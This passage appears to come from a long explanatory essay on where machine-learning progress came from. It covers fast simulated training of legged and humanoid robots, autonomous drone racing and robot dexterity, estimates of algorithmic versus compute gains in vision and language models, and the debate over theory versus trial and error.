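Simulators had been fast enough for some time. In 2012 the simulator MuJoCo could calculate the motion of a simple humanoid about 400,000 times a second on a 12-core machine. At that rate, 250 million steps of practice would take about ten minutes with one calculation per step, or under two hours with ten. This estimate leaves out the time spent on learning, and ANYmal is a different robot, but slow simulation alone hardly explains a seven-year wait. The learning algorithm that Hwangbo and colleagues used, a predecessor of PPO, appeared only in 2015,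 and the policy still needed their motor network before it could work on the robot.

### From hours to less than a minute

Rudin and colleagues cut the time needed to train four-legged robots' policies for difficult ground from 12 to 120 hours to 20 minutes. Training times this short came later for humanoids, which have more joints and fall more easily. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained humanoid policies on a single gaming chip and ran policies on two models of real humanoid. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, brought the time below a minute, though so far only in simulation. Their figures also exclude start-up and compilation, which can take up to three minutes.

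| Work | Task | Training time | Graphics chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwangbo and colleagues, 2019 | Four legs, walking | about 4 hours | 1 |
| Rudin and colleagues, 2021 | Four legs, flat ground | under 4 minutes | 1 |
| Rudin and colleagues, 2021 | Four legs, rough ground and stairs | under 20 minutes | 1 |
| Seo and colleagues, 2025 | Humanoid, rough ground | 15 minutes | 1 |
| Bohlinger and Peters, 2026 | Humanoid, rough ground | 2.5 minutes | 1 |
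| Bohlinger and Peters, 2026 | Humanoid, rough ground | 46 seconds | 4 |

The tasks and chips differ, so the table cannot show how much of the gain came from hardware. Several narrower comparisons can.

OpenAI had trained a simulated robot hand to turn a cube in 30 hours, using 6,144 processor cores for the physics and eight graphics chips for the learning. In *Isaac Gym*, Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021) at NVIDIA, which makes the chips, got similar performance in about one hour on one graphics chip. They had rewritten the simulator to run physics, rewards and learning all on that chip, which avoided copying data to and from the processor. Their chip was only one generation newer than OpenAI's, so most of the gain must have come from the redesign. The gain was smaller for a network with memory, whose training time fell from 17 hours to 6.

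More computing power does not automatically shorten training. Rudin and colleagues found that simulating more robots at once helped up to about 4,000, after which the gains slowed. The training algorithm, PPO, needs about half a second of continuous motion from each robot. With too many robots, the program has to cut each one's turn shorter than that to keep the amount of data manageable, and the policy gets worse.

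Seo and colleagues changed the algorithm but used the same chip. They used two methods from 2018 that store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, whereas PPO discards its data after each round of updates. Both methods trained walking policies much faster than PPO. A straightforward version of one of them, SAC, had been unstable on humanoids. The team fixed this mostly by tuning, for example by averaging two estimates of future reward instead of taking the lower one, as is usual. The core algorithm was already seven years old, and the team's contribution was finding settings that worked with thousands of robots.

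### Learning through a model of the robot

The largest algorithmic gain is in motion tracking, where a humanoid has to copy recorded human movements. PPO treats the simulator as a black box and learns which actions are good by trying them. Liao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *SuperMimic*, instead train a second network, called a world model, to predict the robot's next state, *s*(next) = *f*(*s*, *a*), from its state *s* and action *a*. Because *f* is a network, automatic differentiation can calculate how a small change in the action would change the reward *r*:

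d*r*/d*a* = (∂*r*/∂*s*(next)) × (∂*f*/∂*a*).

The program applies this rule through 32 predicted steps, or 0.64 seconds of motion, to calculate directly which way to adjust each action. The world model also runs more than ten times faster than the simulator.

In a controlled comparison with the same motions, rewards and network sizes, SuperMimic reached its target score in 1.2 hours on one chip, while PPO had not reached it after 18 hours on eight chips. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore at least 120-fold in chip-hours. It may be much larger, since doubling PPO's chips from four to eight raised its final score only from 0.70 to 0.72. The PPO runs used settings from earlier work, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

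Liao and colleagues also compared SuperMimic with SONIC, a controller trained with PPO on 128 chips for a week. After three hours of training on one chip, SuperMimic failed on 25 of 129,514 motions, while SONIC failed on 179. SuperMimic used about 7,000 times fewer chip-hours. Its chip was up to 5.5 times faster, and SONIC trained on 2.3 times as much motion data, but dividing by both numbers still leaves a factor of more than 500. SuperMimic's policy also controlled a real humanoid through a skipping jump, a side roll and two flips.

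SuperMimic starts its predicted motions from states that the simulated robot has visited, an approach Sutton described in 1991. Animators had also already trained simulated characters through learned models. Liao and colleagues made this kind of training work for a large collection of motions and a real humanoid.

Others soon made the method faster. Chen (2026), in *BlinkMimic*, writes the training time as

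*T* = *c* × (*N*(fit) + *N*(tail)),

where *c* is the time per round of training, *N*(fit) is the number of rounds until the average score is good enough, and *N*(tail) is the number needed to remove the last failures. On one gaming chip, Chen cut the time for 40 motion clips from 7.4 minutes to 3.4. Each round became only about 8% shorter, so on a log scale nearly 90% of the gain came from needing fewer rounds.

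Chen then removed the ingredients one at a time. Without an optimizer called Muon, the policy never reached the target. Another ingredient was extra practice just before the places where the policy fails. A mathematical argument supported it, but training reached the target slightly sooner without it. With only three runs per test, that difference may be noise.

Chen's program runs barely faster on an H100, a much more expensive data-center chip, because each round is a long chain of small operations that must run in order. Bohlinger and Peters shortened the chain and ran different parts of the training on different chips. For walking, their method was 3.8 times faster than SAC on the same type of chip, and using four chips made it another 3.2 times faster. On a log scale, the new method accounts for about 53% of the total speedup and the extra chips for 47%, though the extra chips helped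 only because the team had found a way to divide the work among them.

A robot can learn without a simulator if its algorithm is efficient enough. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues trained a real four-legged robot to walk with eight minutes of practice. ANYmal's 34 days of simulated practice were about 6,000 times as long, although ANYmal also had to learn to climb stairs.

### Drone racing

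Drone racing tests learned control at speeds where a late command can cause a crash. In 2019 Lockheed Martin and the Drone Racing League offered a million-dollar prize for a drone that could fly a course by itself. *AlphaPilot*, a paper from that competition, says autonomous drones are still far from human performance.

In 2022 a drone called Swift raced three human champions and won several races against each. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023) trained its policy in simulation and added data from the physical world, much as Hwangbo and colleagues had done with ANYmal's motors. Swift estimated its speed and position using only its onboard sensors.

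In 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a race in Abu Dhabi, where it beat three former human world champions (DeGeurin, 2026, *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*). According to a Chinese newspaper article, *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里* (张, 2026), the drone's system, MonoRace, finds the gates with a single forward-facing camera and combines the images with motion sensor data and a model of the drone to estimate its position. A small neural network then sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second, so at its top speed of 100 kilometers an hour the drone travels less than six centimeters between commands.

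That network runs on the flight controller, a tiny chip that handles basic stabilization on ordinary drones. Skydio's camera drones also update their controls 500 times a second, according to Majumdar, but they solve a large optimization problem to do so. MonoRace needs much less computation in flight because most of the computation happens during training.

The organizers in Abu Dhabi supplied the drones, so a better onboard computer cannot explain why MonoRace beat the other autonomous teams. *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* (Brejlová) describes a more recent US contest that likewise gave every team the same drone, with one camera and no GPS. When the hardware is identical, differences between the teams come from their software and how they trained it.

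### Handling objects

Robots have improved much less at using their hands. Brooks points out in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that a computer-controlled arm was stacking blocks in 1961, and that the most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Faster computers did improve grippers in one way, by letting them use a mounted camera to guide their movements. This would have taken too much computation for an affordable product in the 1970s.

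Simulation works for some of these tasks. Engineers can use *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a free set of training tools, to train policies for robot hands and arms on one graphics chip. Some of these policies work from camera images and need no further training on the real robot. But engineers have to build a simulation and a reward for each task, which is much harder for a crumpled shirt than for a flight of stairs.

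The main alternative is learning from demonstration. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records what the robot sees, *o*, and what the person makes it do, *a*. Training then adjusts a policy π to minimize the average of |π(*o*) − *a*|² over the recordings, so that the robot does what the person would have done. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson as saying that people typically record an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. Three hundred recordings of 20 seconds make 100 minutes of data for one task.

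Companies hope to escape this task-by-task work with robot foundation models, large networks trained on many tasks at once, by analogy with language models. A lack of computing power does not seem to be holding them back. SONIC used an unusually large amount of computation for a robot controller, but the total was at most about 1.4 × 10²² operations, the number its 128 chips could perform running at full 16-bit speed all week. According to Epoch AI's figures, the language model Grok 4 used around 5 × 10²⁶, some 35,000 times more. SONIC copies movements, so it does not show how much computation a general-purpose robot would need. But investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps billions, into training humanoids, and a company with that much money could buy far more computation than SONIC used if it had suitable data to train on.

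When Liao and colleagues increased the recorded human movement used to train SuperMimic from 1 hour to 264 hours, the world model's prediction error stayed about the same, and the computation needed to reach a given score grew only slowly. They attribute this to the body and the physics being the same in every movement. The result is unlikely to hold for handling objects, because a towel, a jar and a shirt button each behave differently. SuperMimic has so far trained only on flat ground with nothing to pick up.

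### More data, better engineering or a sense of touch

The most popular answer is to collect more data. The robot maker Figure plans to train its humanoids on first-person video of people doing everyday tasks, and Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts and pick things up. Russ Tedrake, whose earlier work on gliders and walking relied on explicit equations, now leads robotics research at the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), which is developing what it calls large behavior models. In *The robot race is fueling a fight for training data*, he compares the field's current pace to "being strapped to the front of a rocket". He says this is different from the many waves of hype he has seen in more than 20 years.

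The results for walking and drone racing support Tedrake's impression. They give less support to the idea that the amount of data matters most, since SuperMimic outperformed SONIC with a better algorithm and less than half as much motion data. For object handling, it is hard to tell how much more data would help while the recordings leave out so much. Holson lists what is usually missing, including wrist forces, fine finger control and any sense of touch. He estimates that robots trained on such recordings are accurate to one to three centimeters, which is enough to fold towels but not to fasten a button.

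Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that robots can catch up with language models by collecting demonstrations. In 2025 he described a "100,000-year data gap", based on how long a person would need to read the text used to train a language model. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would read about 13 trillion words in that time. Goldberg recommends using "good old-fashioned engineering" to make robots useful enough to sell, so that they can gather data while they work.

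As Majumdar described them in 2023, Amazon's warehouse robots recognized packages with learned vision, then used explicit models to plan the arm's movement and the force on each suction cup. Warehouse robots from the company Covariant checked whether a suction cup had sealed and used the result as a training label, with no person involved. A robot that picked up an item every ten seconds around the clock would produce about three million such labels a year. This is a realistic way to get a lot of data, but most of it would be about suction cups and would teach a robot little about using fingers.

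Brooks thinks that companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. He argues that learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record them and which parts of the signal to keep. Nobody has done this for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors of several kinds, and video captures none of what they sense. Brooks also doubts that a policy is the right thing to learn, because people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch rather than react afresh at each moment. He expects profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. His own company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and potential investors have asked him why it makes them when humanoids are coming.

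His most vivid evidence is an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. But she did light it, using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand, so the experiment shows that touch makes the task much easier, but not that the task requires it. Robots that fold laundry without touch also suggest that some manual tasks can be done without it.

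ANYmal's motors are better evidence for Brooks's general point. No amount of simulated practice would have taught the robot to walk while the simulator modeled its motors incorrectly, but less than four minutes of the right measurements solved the problem. Researchers are still working out what to measure for hands. One group at MIT attaches a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove, about ten centimeters from the wearer's hand. The wearer moves the robot's fingers by moving their own and feels some of the resistance at the joints, while the system records what the robot's hand touches.

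## Vision and language models: how much came from better algorithms

Developers of image recognizers and language models have reported scores and training details for hundreds of models since 2012, while robotics has no long record of comparable training runs. Researchers use the vision and language records to estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown, usually without rerunning old software.

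### How researchers estimate the rate

The most direct method is to pick a score and track how much training compute a model needs to reach it. If the requirement falls from *C*₁ operations to *C*₂ over *T* years, algorithmic efficiency has grown each year by a factor of

(*C*₁/*C*₂)^(1/*T*).

The formula needs only two models with about the same score, so it is easy to misuse. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's review of the published estimates, written for Epoch AI, takes its most extreme example from 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, a fivefold gain in a month compounds to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

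The main alternative is to fit one formula to many models at once. In its simplest form it is

score = *a* + *b* ln *C* + *d* × *t*,

where *C* is a model's training compute and *t* is its release date in years. At the same compute, a model released a year later scores *d* points higher. An older model would need e^(*d*/*b*) times as much compute to gain those points, so that factor is the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency. If ten times the compute adds 10 points and each year adds 5, a year of progress is worth √10, or about 3.2 times the compute.

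Both methods depend on the choice of score. Ho (2024) pointed out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that the answer may change with the benchmark, or standard test. Long-run trends are also hard to measure because models soon get nearly everything right on most benchmarks.

### AlexNet's accuracy for a forty-fourth of the computation

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI used the direct method in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They found that matching AlexNet's 2012 accuracy on the ImageNet test took 44 times less computation seven years later, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year, or a doubling every 15 months. They noted that Moore's law would have made computation about 11 times cheaper over the same period.

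The factor of 44 is a ratio of operation counts, and a faster chip does not change how many operations a training run needs. The factor of 11 from hardware is therefore a separate gain. Some readers have taken it to be part of the 44, which would leave only a factor of four for software. A run that needs 44 times fewer operations, each costing an eleventh as much, is about 480 times cheaper. On a log scale, algorithms account for 61% of that saving and hardware for 39%.

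This comparison leaves out the growth in spending and gives no credit for reaching accuracies that AlexNet never reached.

### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* fitted a statistical model to about a hundred image recognizers across the whole range of accuracy. It found that better algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's slower rate. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* uses Shapley values to attribute roughly 45% of the progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to larger data sets. Most of the better algorithms got more out of the same compute, and fewer got more out of the same number of images.

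*Algorithmic progress in language models* applied the same approach to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, measuring how well each predicted text. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold gain a year, but the paper concluded that growth in compute had contributed more. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combined this rate with 4.5-fold yearly growth in training compute and attributed 40% of the total gain, in log terms, to algorithms. Using two newer estimates of algorithmic progress raised that share to 46% and 52%.

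These shares are close to an even split, but the rates behind them are very uncertain.

### Why the newer estimates disagree

Ho's review lists several estimates from 2025. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker studied the length of the tasks that models can complete, and Ho and colleagues used an index that combines many benchmarks. Aaron Scher's best guess was much higher, 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

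| Estimate | Measure of performance | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | – |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | ImageNet accuracy | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | text prediction | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3×, later widened to 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | length of tasks | about 3× | 2–40× |
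| Ho and colleagues | index of benchmarks | 6× | 2–50× |

Ho's own best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. If training compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms account for 59% of the combined growth on a log scale, but that share ranges from 30% to 71% across his interval. The evidence therefore can't show whether algorithms or compute contributed more. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", though he still thinks efficiency grows several-fold a year, because different methods agree on that much. He also notes that OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on a broad knowledge test, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

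A more basic problem is that the fitted formulas usually assume all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed that this assumption can badly distort the result. If developers with better algorithms also use more compute, gains from their algorithms are counted as gains from compute, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If they use less compute, the estimate is too high.

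A small example shows how large the error can be. Let *g* be the true growth rate of efficiency and *k* the growth rate of average compute, both as natural logarithms. Suppose that within any year, a developer with ten times the average compute has algorithms 10^*r* times as efficient as average. The fitted formula then finds a growth rate of

(*g* − *rk*) / (1 + *r*)

instead of *g*. If efficiency really grows threefold a year and compute fivefold, *r* = 0.2 leads to an estimate of 1.9-fold a year and *r* = −0.2 to an estimate of 5.9-fold. Yet *r* = 0.2 means only that the developer with ten times the compute has algorithms about 1.6 times as efficient. Ho, a lead author of the paper Whitfill criticized, accepts that its growth rate could be as much as nine times too high.

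### Is there a "secret sauce"?

One remedy is to estimate each developer's efficiency separately. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure was MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects. With *y* as the share of correct answers, their formula is

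ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = *a* + *b* log *C* + period + developer + remainder,

where the remainder covers whatever is peculiar to one model. Ten times the compute raises the left side by 0.79, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2.

Between the first and last periods, algorithmic progress shared by all developers had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so this is roughly 3.4-fold a year, close to several of the estimates above. Differences between developers were larger. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Within a single company, an especially efficient model could be 41 times as compute-efficient as an inefficient one. Estimating a separate effect for each developer therefore removes only part of the bias that Whitfill described.

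Even so, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models to compute, which grew about 5,000-fold at the frontier. On a log scale, that growth accounts for about 81% of the combined gain from compute and shared algorithms.

But 5,000-fold looks too high for the field as a whole. The best early model in the comparison is Meta's Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 that March. The best late model is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025. If training compute had grown fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for leading models, it would have increased about 13-fold between those dates. The log share of compute would then be 56%, much closer to the even split in other studies.

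Algorithms matter more if the score is held fixed. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score of 15%, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell 8,000-fold. Developers' own techniques and shared progress contributed about equally to that decline.

### Cheaper answers

Algorithms account for a still larger share of the fall in the cost of using a model. *The Price of Progress* attributes a price drop of about 1.3-fold a year to hardware and threefold to algorithms, so algorithms account for about 81% of the fall on a log scale. For a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, Tadepalli reports the study's figure for algorithms as 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

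The hardware share is small partly because it covers only cheaper computation, not higher spending. Part of the threefold gain probably also came from spending. Developers can lower running costs by training a smaller model for longer, or by training it to imitate a larger one. Tadepalli cites estimates that a tenfold saving on each answer takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A study of prices would count such a saving as algorithmic progress even if it came from a longer training run.

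### Better data or better algorithms?

Most of these studies count all progress not due to compute as algorithmic. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that much of this progress came from better training data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which uses almost the same design and training method as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of computer-generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much like the tests later used to evaluate it.

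He also cites spending on data. The data-labeling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from AI developers who pay experts to write questions and worked answers. But he offers no measurements, and he says that data explains "certainly not all" of the progress and that new training methods and network designs seemed to be contributing more by 2025 than in the previous few years. He suggests testing the idea by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute.

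*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes almost exactly this experiment. The team took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The oldest text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest came from a much larger part of the web, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

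At the largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, switching to the newest text helped as much as 12 times more compute, and switching to the newest recipe helped as much as 3.7 times more. The team describes this as 3.24 times more gain from data, but on a log scale the gain from data was 1.9 times as large as the gain from the recipe, or about two thirds of the total. That share is approximate because the gains overlapped. Multiplying them gives a 44-fold improvement, but changing both the text and the recipe brought only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

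Better data may also matter less for large models. Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much compute as the largest run in this experiment, and the team expects bigger models to cope better with poor text. The result also depends on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, which includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than models trained on the older web pages, probably because the extra material was little help with general multiple-choice questions in English. This fits Millidge's argument, since he largely uses "high-quality" to mean data that resembles the test.

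Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), is more skeptical. He studied a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed accuracy at predicting text as fast as possible. All entrants use the same data, so better data can't explain their gains, which he estimates at 1.6-fold a year since 2019, or about 30-fold in total. Better data would add roughly another tenfold gain, or about 40% of the combined gain on a log scale. Much of that tenfold gain seems to come from how developers used their text, since OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same pages about ten times. Gundlach puts the gain from better text alone at two- to fourfold. He finds the case for data more convincing on specialized benchmarks, such as advanced mathematics.

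Studies of text prediction cannot settle the argument over how much progress came from better data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Gundlach also led, found a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, while the earlier estimates implied about 22,000-fold. In the comments on *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025), a forum post about Millidge's essay, one reader noted that the gap between these figures seemed to leave at most a factor of three for data. Alex Fogelson, a coauthor of the paper, replied that the team had not claimed this. They had measured how well models predict text, and better data may improve test scores without improving text prediction much.

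If Millidge is right, credit moves from algorithms to data, but the share credited to compute mostly stays the same. The exception is data that comes from a larger model. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute, an apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency. But BERT had to be trained first, so the total was 103% of BERT's training compute. The 3% figure is fair for a developer who already has the large model, but it understates the compute needed to reach that performance from scratch. Microsoft's high efficiency in the study by Mertens and colleagues may partly reflect this, since its small Phi models were trained on text generated by larger models.

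### Training after the initial training

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then teach it to follow instructions and to reason through problems before answering. Improvements increasingly come from this later stage, called post-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of capability and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

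Estimates of algorithmic progress mostly leave out gains from post-training. To calculate how much compute a better method saves, researchers need to know how much compute each model used, but companies publish little about post-training. Anthropic has suggested that post-training improves threefold a year, but called this an informal estimate and gave no reasoning.

In 2025 Ho and Arden Berg estimated that early reasoning models improved efficiency about tenfold on certain science and mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares this with the gain from the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. But reasoning models also do more computation for every answer. A measure based only on training compute counts the whole improvement as better software, even though some of it comes from this extra computation.

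### A digit recognizer from 1989

Rerunning an old system, as in the tests of solvers and chess programs, avoids some of these problems. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2022) rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Training took three days on the original workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, nearly 3,000 times faster.

The original images seem to be lost, so he used similar ones from a later collection, with 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. He then added modern methods one after another.

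| Version | Errors on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|
| 1989 method | 82 |
| Modern measure of training error | 87 |
| Modern optimizer added | 72 |
| Slightly shifted copies of the images added | 43 |
| Dropout and simpler units added | 32 |
| 1989 method, seven times as much data | 54 |
| Modern methods, seven times as much data | 24 |

With the new measure of training error, the network fit its training images perfectly but made slightly more mistakes on new ones, because it had memorized too much. Shifting the images by a pixel gave it more varied examples, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, kept it from relying too heavily on any one part.

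The faster computer alone would have left the number of errors at 82. Karpathy also found that training the old version for longer helped little. The modern methods cut errors by about 60%, and training with them would have taken about 12 days on the 1989 workstation instead of three. After that he ran out of easy improvements. He concluded that a researcher sent back to 1989 would eventually need a bigger computer, because further progress would require a larger network.

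### GPT-2 for $73

In January 2026 Karpathy spent about $73 training a model that slightly outperformed GPT-2 on a set of 22 benchmarks. OpenAI had spent around $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, about 590 times as much. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy attributes the drop in cost to better chips, software, algorithms and data, but does not say how much each contributed. His figures and Gundlach's are enough for a rough estimate.

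OpenAI rented 32 devices for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. Karpathy rented eight NVIDIA H100 chips for about three hours at $3 an hour each. OpenAI's 2019 devices had a peak speed of about 420 trillion operations a second, and the H100 has about 990 trillion. A dollar therefore bought 6.3 times as much peak speed with the H100.

Training a network takes about six operations per weight for each token, or piece of text, it processes. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and, by Karpathy's estimate, processed 100 billion tokens, so its training took about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. The 2026 run used 4.33 × 10¹⁹, according to the nanochat project's documentation, which is 21 times fewer. These totals are about 11% of what OpenAI's rented chips could have done at full speed and about 50% of what Karpathy's could have done.

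| Source of the saving | Gain | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips: more peak speed per dollar | 6.3× | 29% |
| Software: chips kept busier | 4.5× | 24% |
| Method and data: fewer operations | 21× | 48% |
| Product | about 590× | |

The share for chips is fairly reliable, but the shares for software and for method and data depend on how many times GPT-2 went through its training text, which OpenAI did not report. If the original run took three times as many operations as assumed here, method and data account for a factor of 62 and software for only 1.5. If it took a third as many, method and data account for a factor of 7 and software for 14.

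Gundlach made a similar calculation for a $672 run that Karpathy completed in 2024. He attributed a factor of about 10 to chips, 3 to fewer operations and 2.25 to better use of the chips. His figure for chips is probably almost double what it should be, because the H100 speed he used applies only to networks in which half the weights are zero. With the H100's speed for other networks, chips account for a factor of about 5.5 and better use of them for about 4.

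The cost fell another ninefold between the 2024 and 2026 runs. Both used the same type of chip, so cheaper hardware can explain very little of that drop. The two runs are not strictly comparable, though, because Karpathy used different benchmarks to decide when he had matched GPT-2.

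## Whether advances in machine learning came from theory or from trial

Even if better algorithms account for about half of the progress in machine learning, their inventors may not have known why they worked. Researchers can derive a better method from theory, or they can try many variations and keep the best one. To find out which they did, we need to know what they understood before the method worked, because an explanation found years later can't have guided the discovery.

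### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won an award for an older paper at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In the acceptance talk, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He and Recht meant that researchers used methods that worked but that they did not understand, and often improved them by trying things until a benchmark score rose.

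In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong, and argued that inventions have almost always come before their theory. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. He also thought that insisting on theory had done harm. Researchers had neglected neural networks for over ten years, partly because nobody could prove that training would converge, even though the networks often worked. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

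LeCun was mostly answering a demand for theory that Rahimi and Recht said they had not made. In a follow-up post, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they wrote that by rigor they mainly meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted controlled experiments that isolate causes, as in physics. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi added that newcomers were confused because experts could not explain their methods in terms of simple parts. The Wright brothers' systematic wind-tunnel tests fit this position at least as well as they fit LeCun's.

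Years later the researcher Thomas Krendl Gilbert told VentureBeat that LeCun's comparison fails because engineers historically understood the mechanisms they relied on. That is doubtful for the early steam engine. But Gilbert also pointed out that engineers who understand how water flows can design a dam of any size, whereas nobody has a comparable theory for large language models. Researchers have since made some progress on the practical question of whether a method that works on a small network will also work on a large one.

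### Batch normalization and gated units

One of the talk's examples was batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google had introduced in 2015. A network trains on small batches of examples. For each unit, the method takes the values *x* across the batch and replaces them with

*y* = γ(*x* − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the batch's mean and standard deviation, and the network learns γ and β. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, reported that an image recognizer reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. The method also let them use a higher learning rate, which means changing the weights more at each step.

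Researchers had long known that networks train faster if their inputs have a mean of zero and a similar spread. Ioffe and Szegedy reasoned that each layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so normalizing those should help too. They thought normalization helped by reducing how much the inputs to later layers shift as the earlier layers learn.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), tested the explanation that batch normalization helps by reducing shifts in the inputs to later layers. They added random noise after the normalization, with a different mean and spread at every step, so that these inputs shifted more than in an ordinary network. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with plain batch normalization, and much better than the ordinary network, which could not train at all with the same noise. They argued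 that normalization makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change, so the network can safely take larger steps. They supported this with measurements and with proofs for a simplified setting.

Ioffe and Szegedy therefore had some basis for their method, but the known rule about inputs was a better guide than their new theory. A simple experiment of the kind Rahimi and Recht had asked for refuted the theory, but by then most deep networks already used the method.

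Noam Shazeer of Google made no claim to understand his improvement to the Transformer. Some of the Transformer's layers compute *f*(*xW*)*W*₂, where *x* is the input, *W* and *W*₂ are tables of weights, and *f* is a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried

(*f*(*xW*) ⊗ *xV*)*W*₂

instead, where ⊗ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so that one acts as a gate on the other. He made the layers a third narrower to keep the amount of computation the same. The table shows the error at predicting missing text, where lower is better.

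| Function *f* | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |
| None | – | 1.648 |

Adding a gate helped with every activation function that Shazeer tested both with and without one. Even a gate with no activation function gave about 70% of the improvement over plain ReLU that SwiGLU, the gated version of Swish, gave. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the results to "divine benevolence". SwiGLU is now common in open language models.

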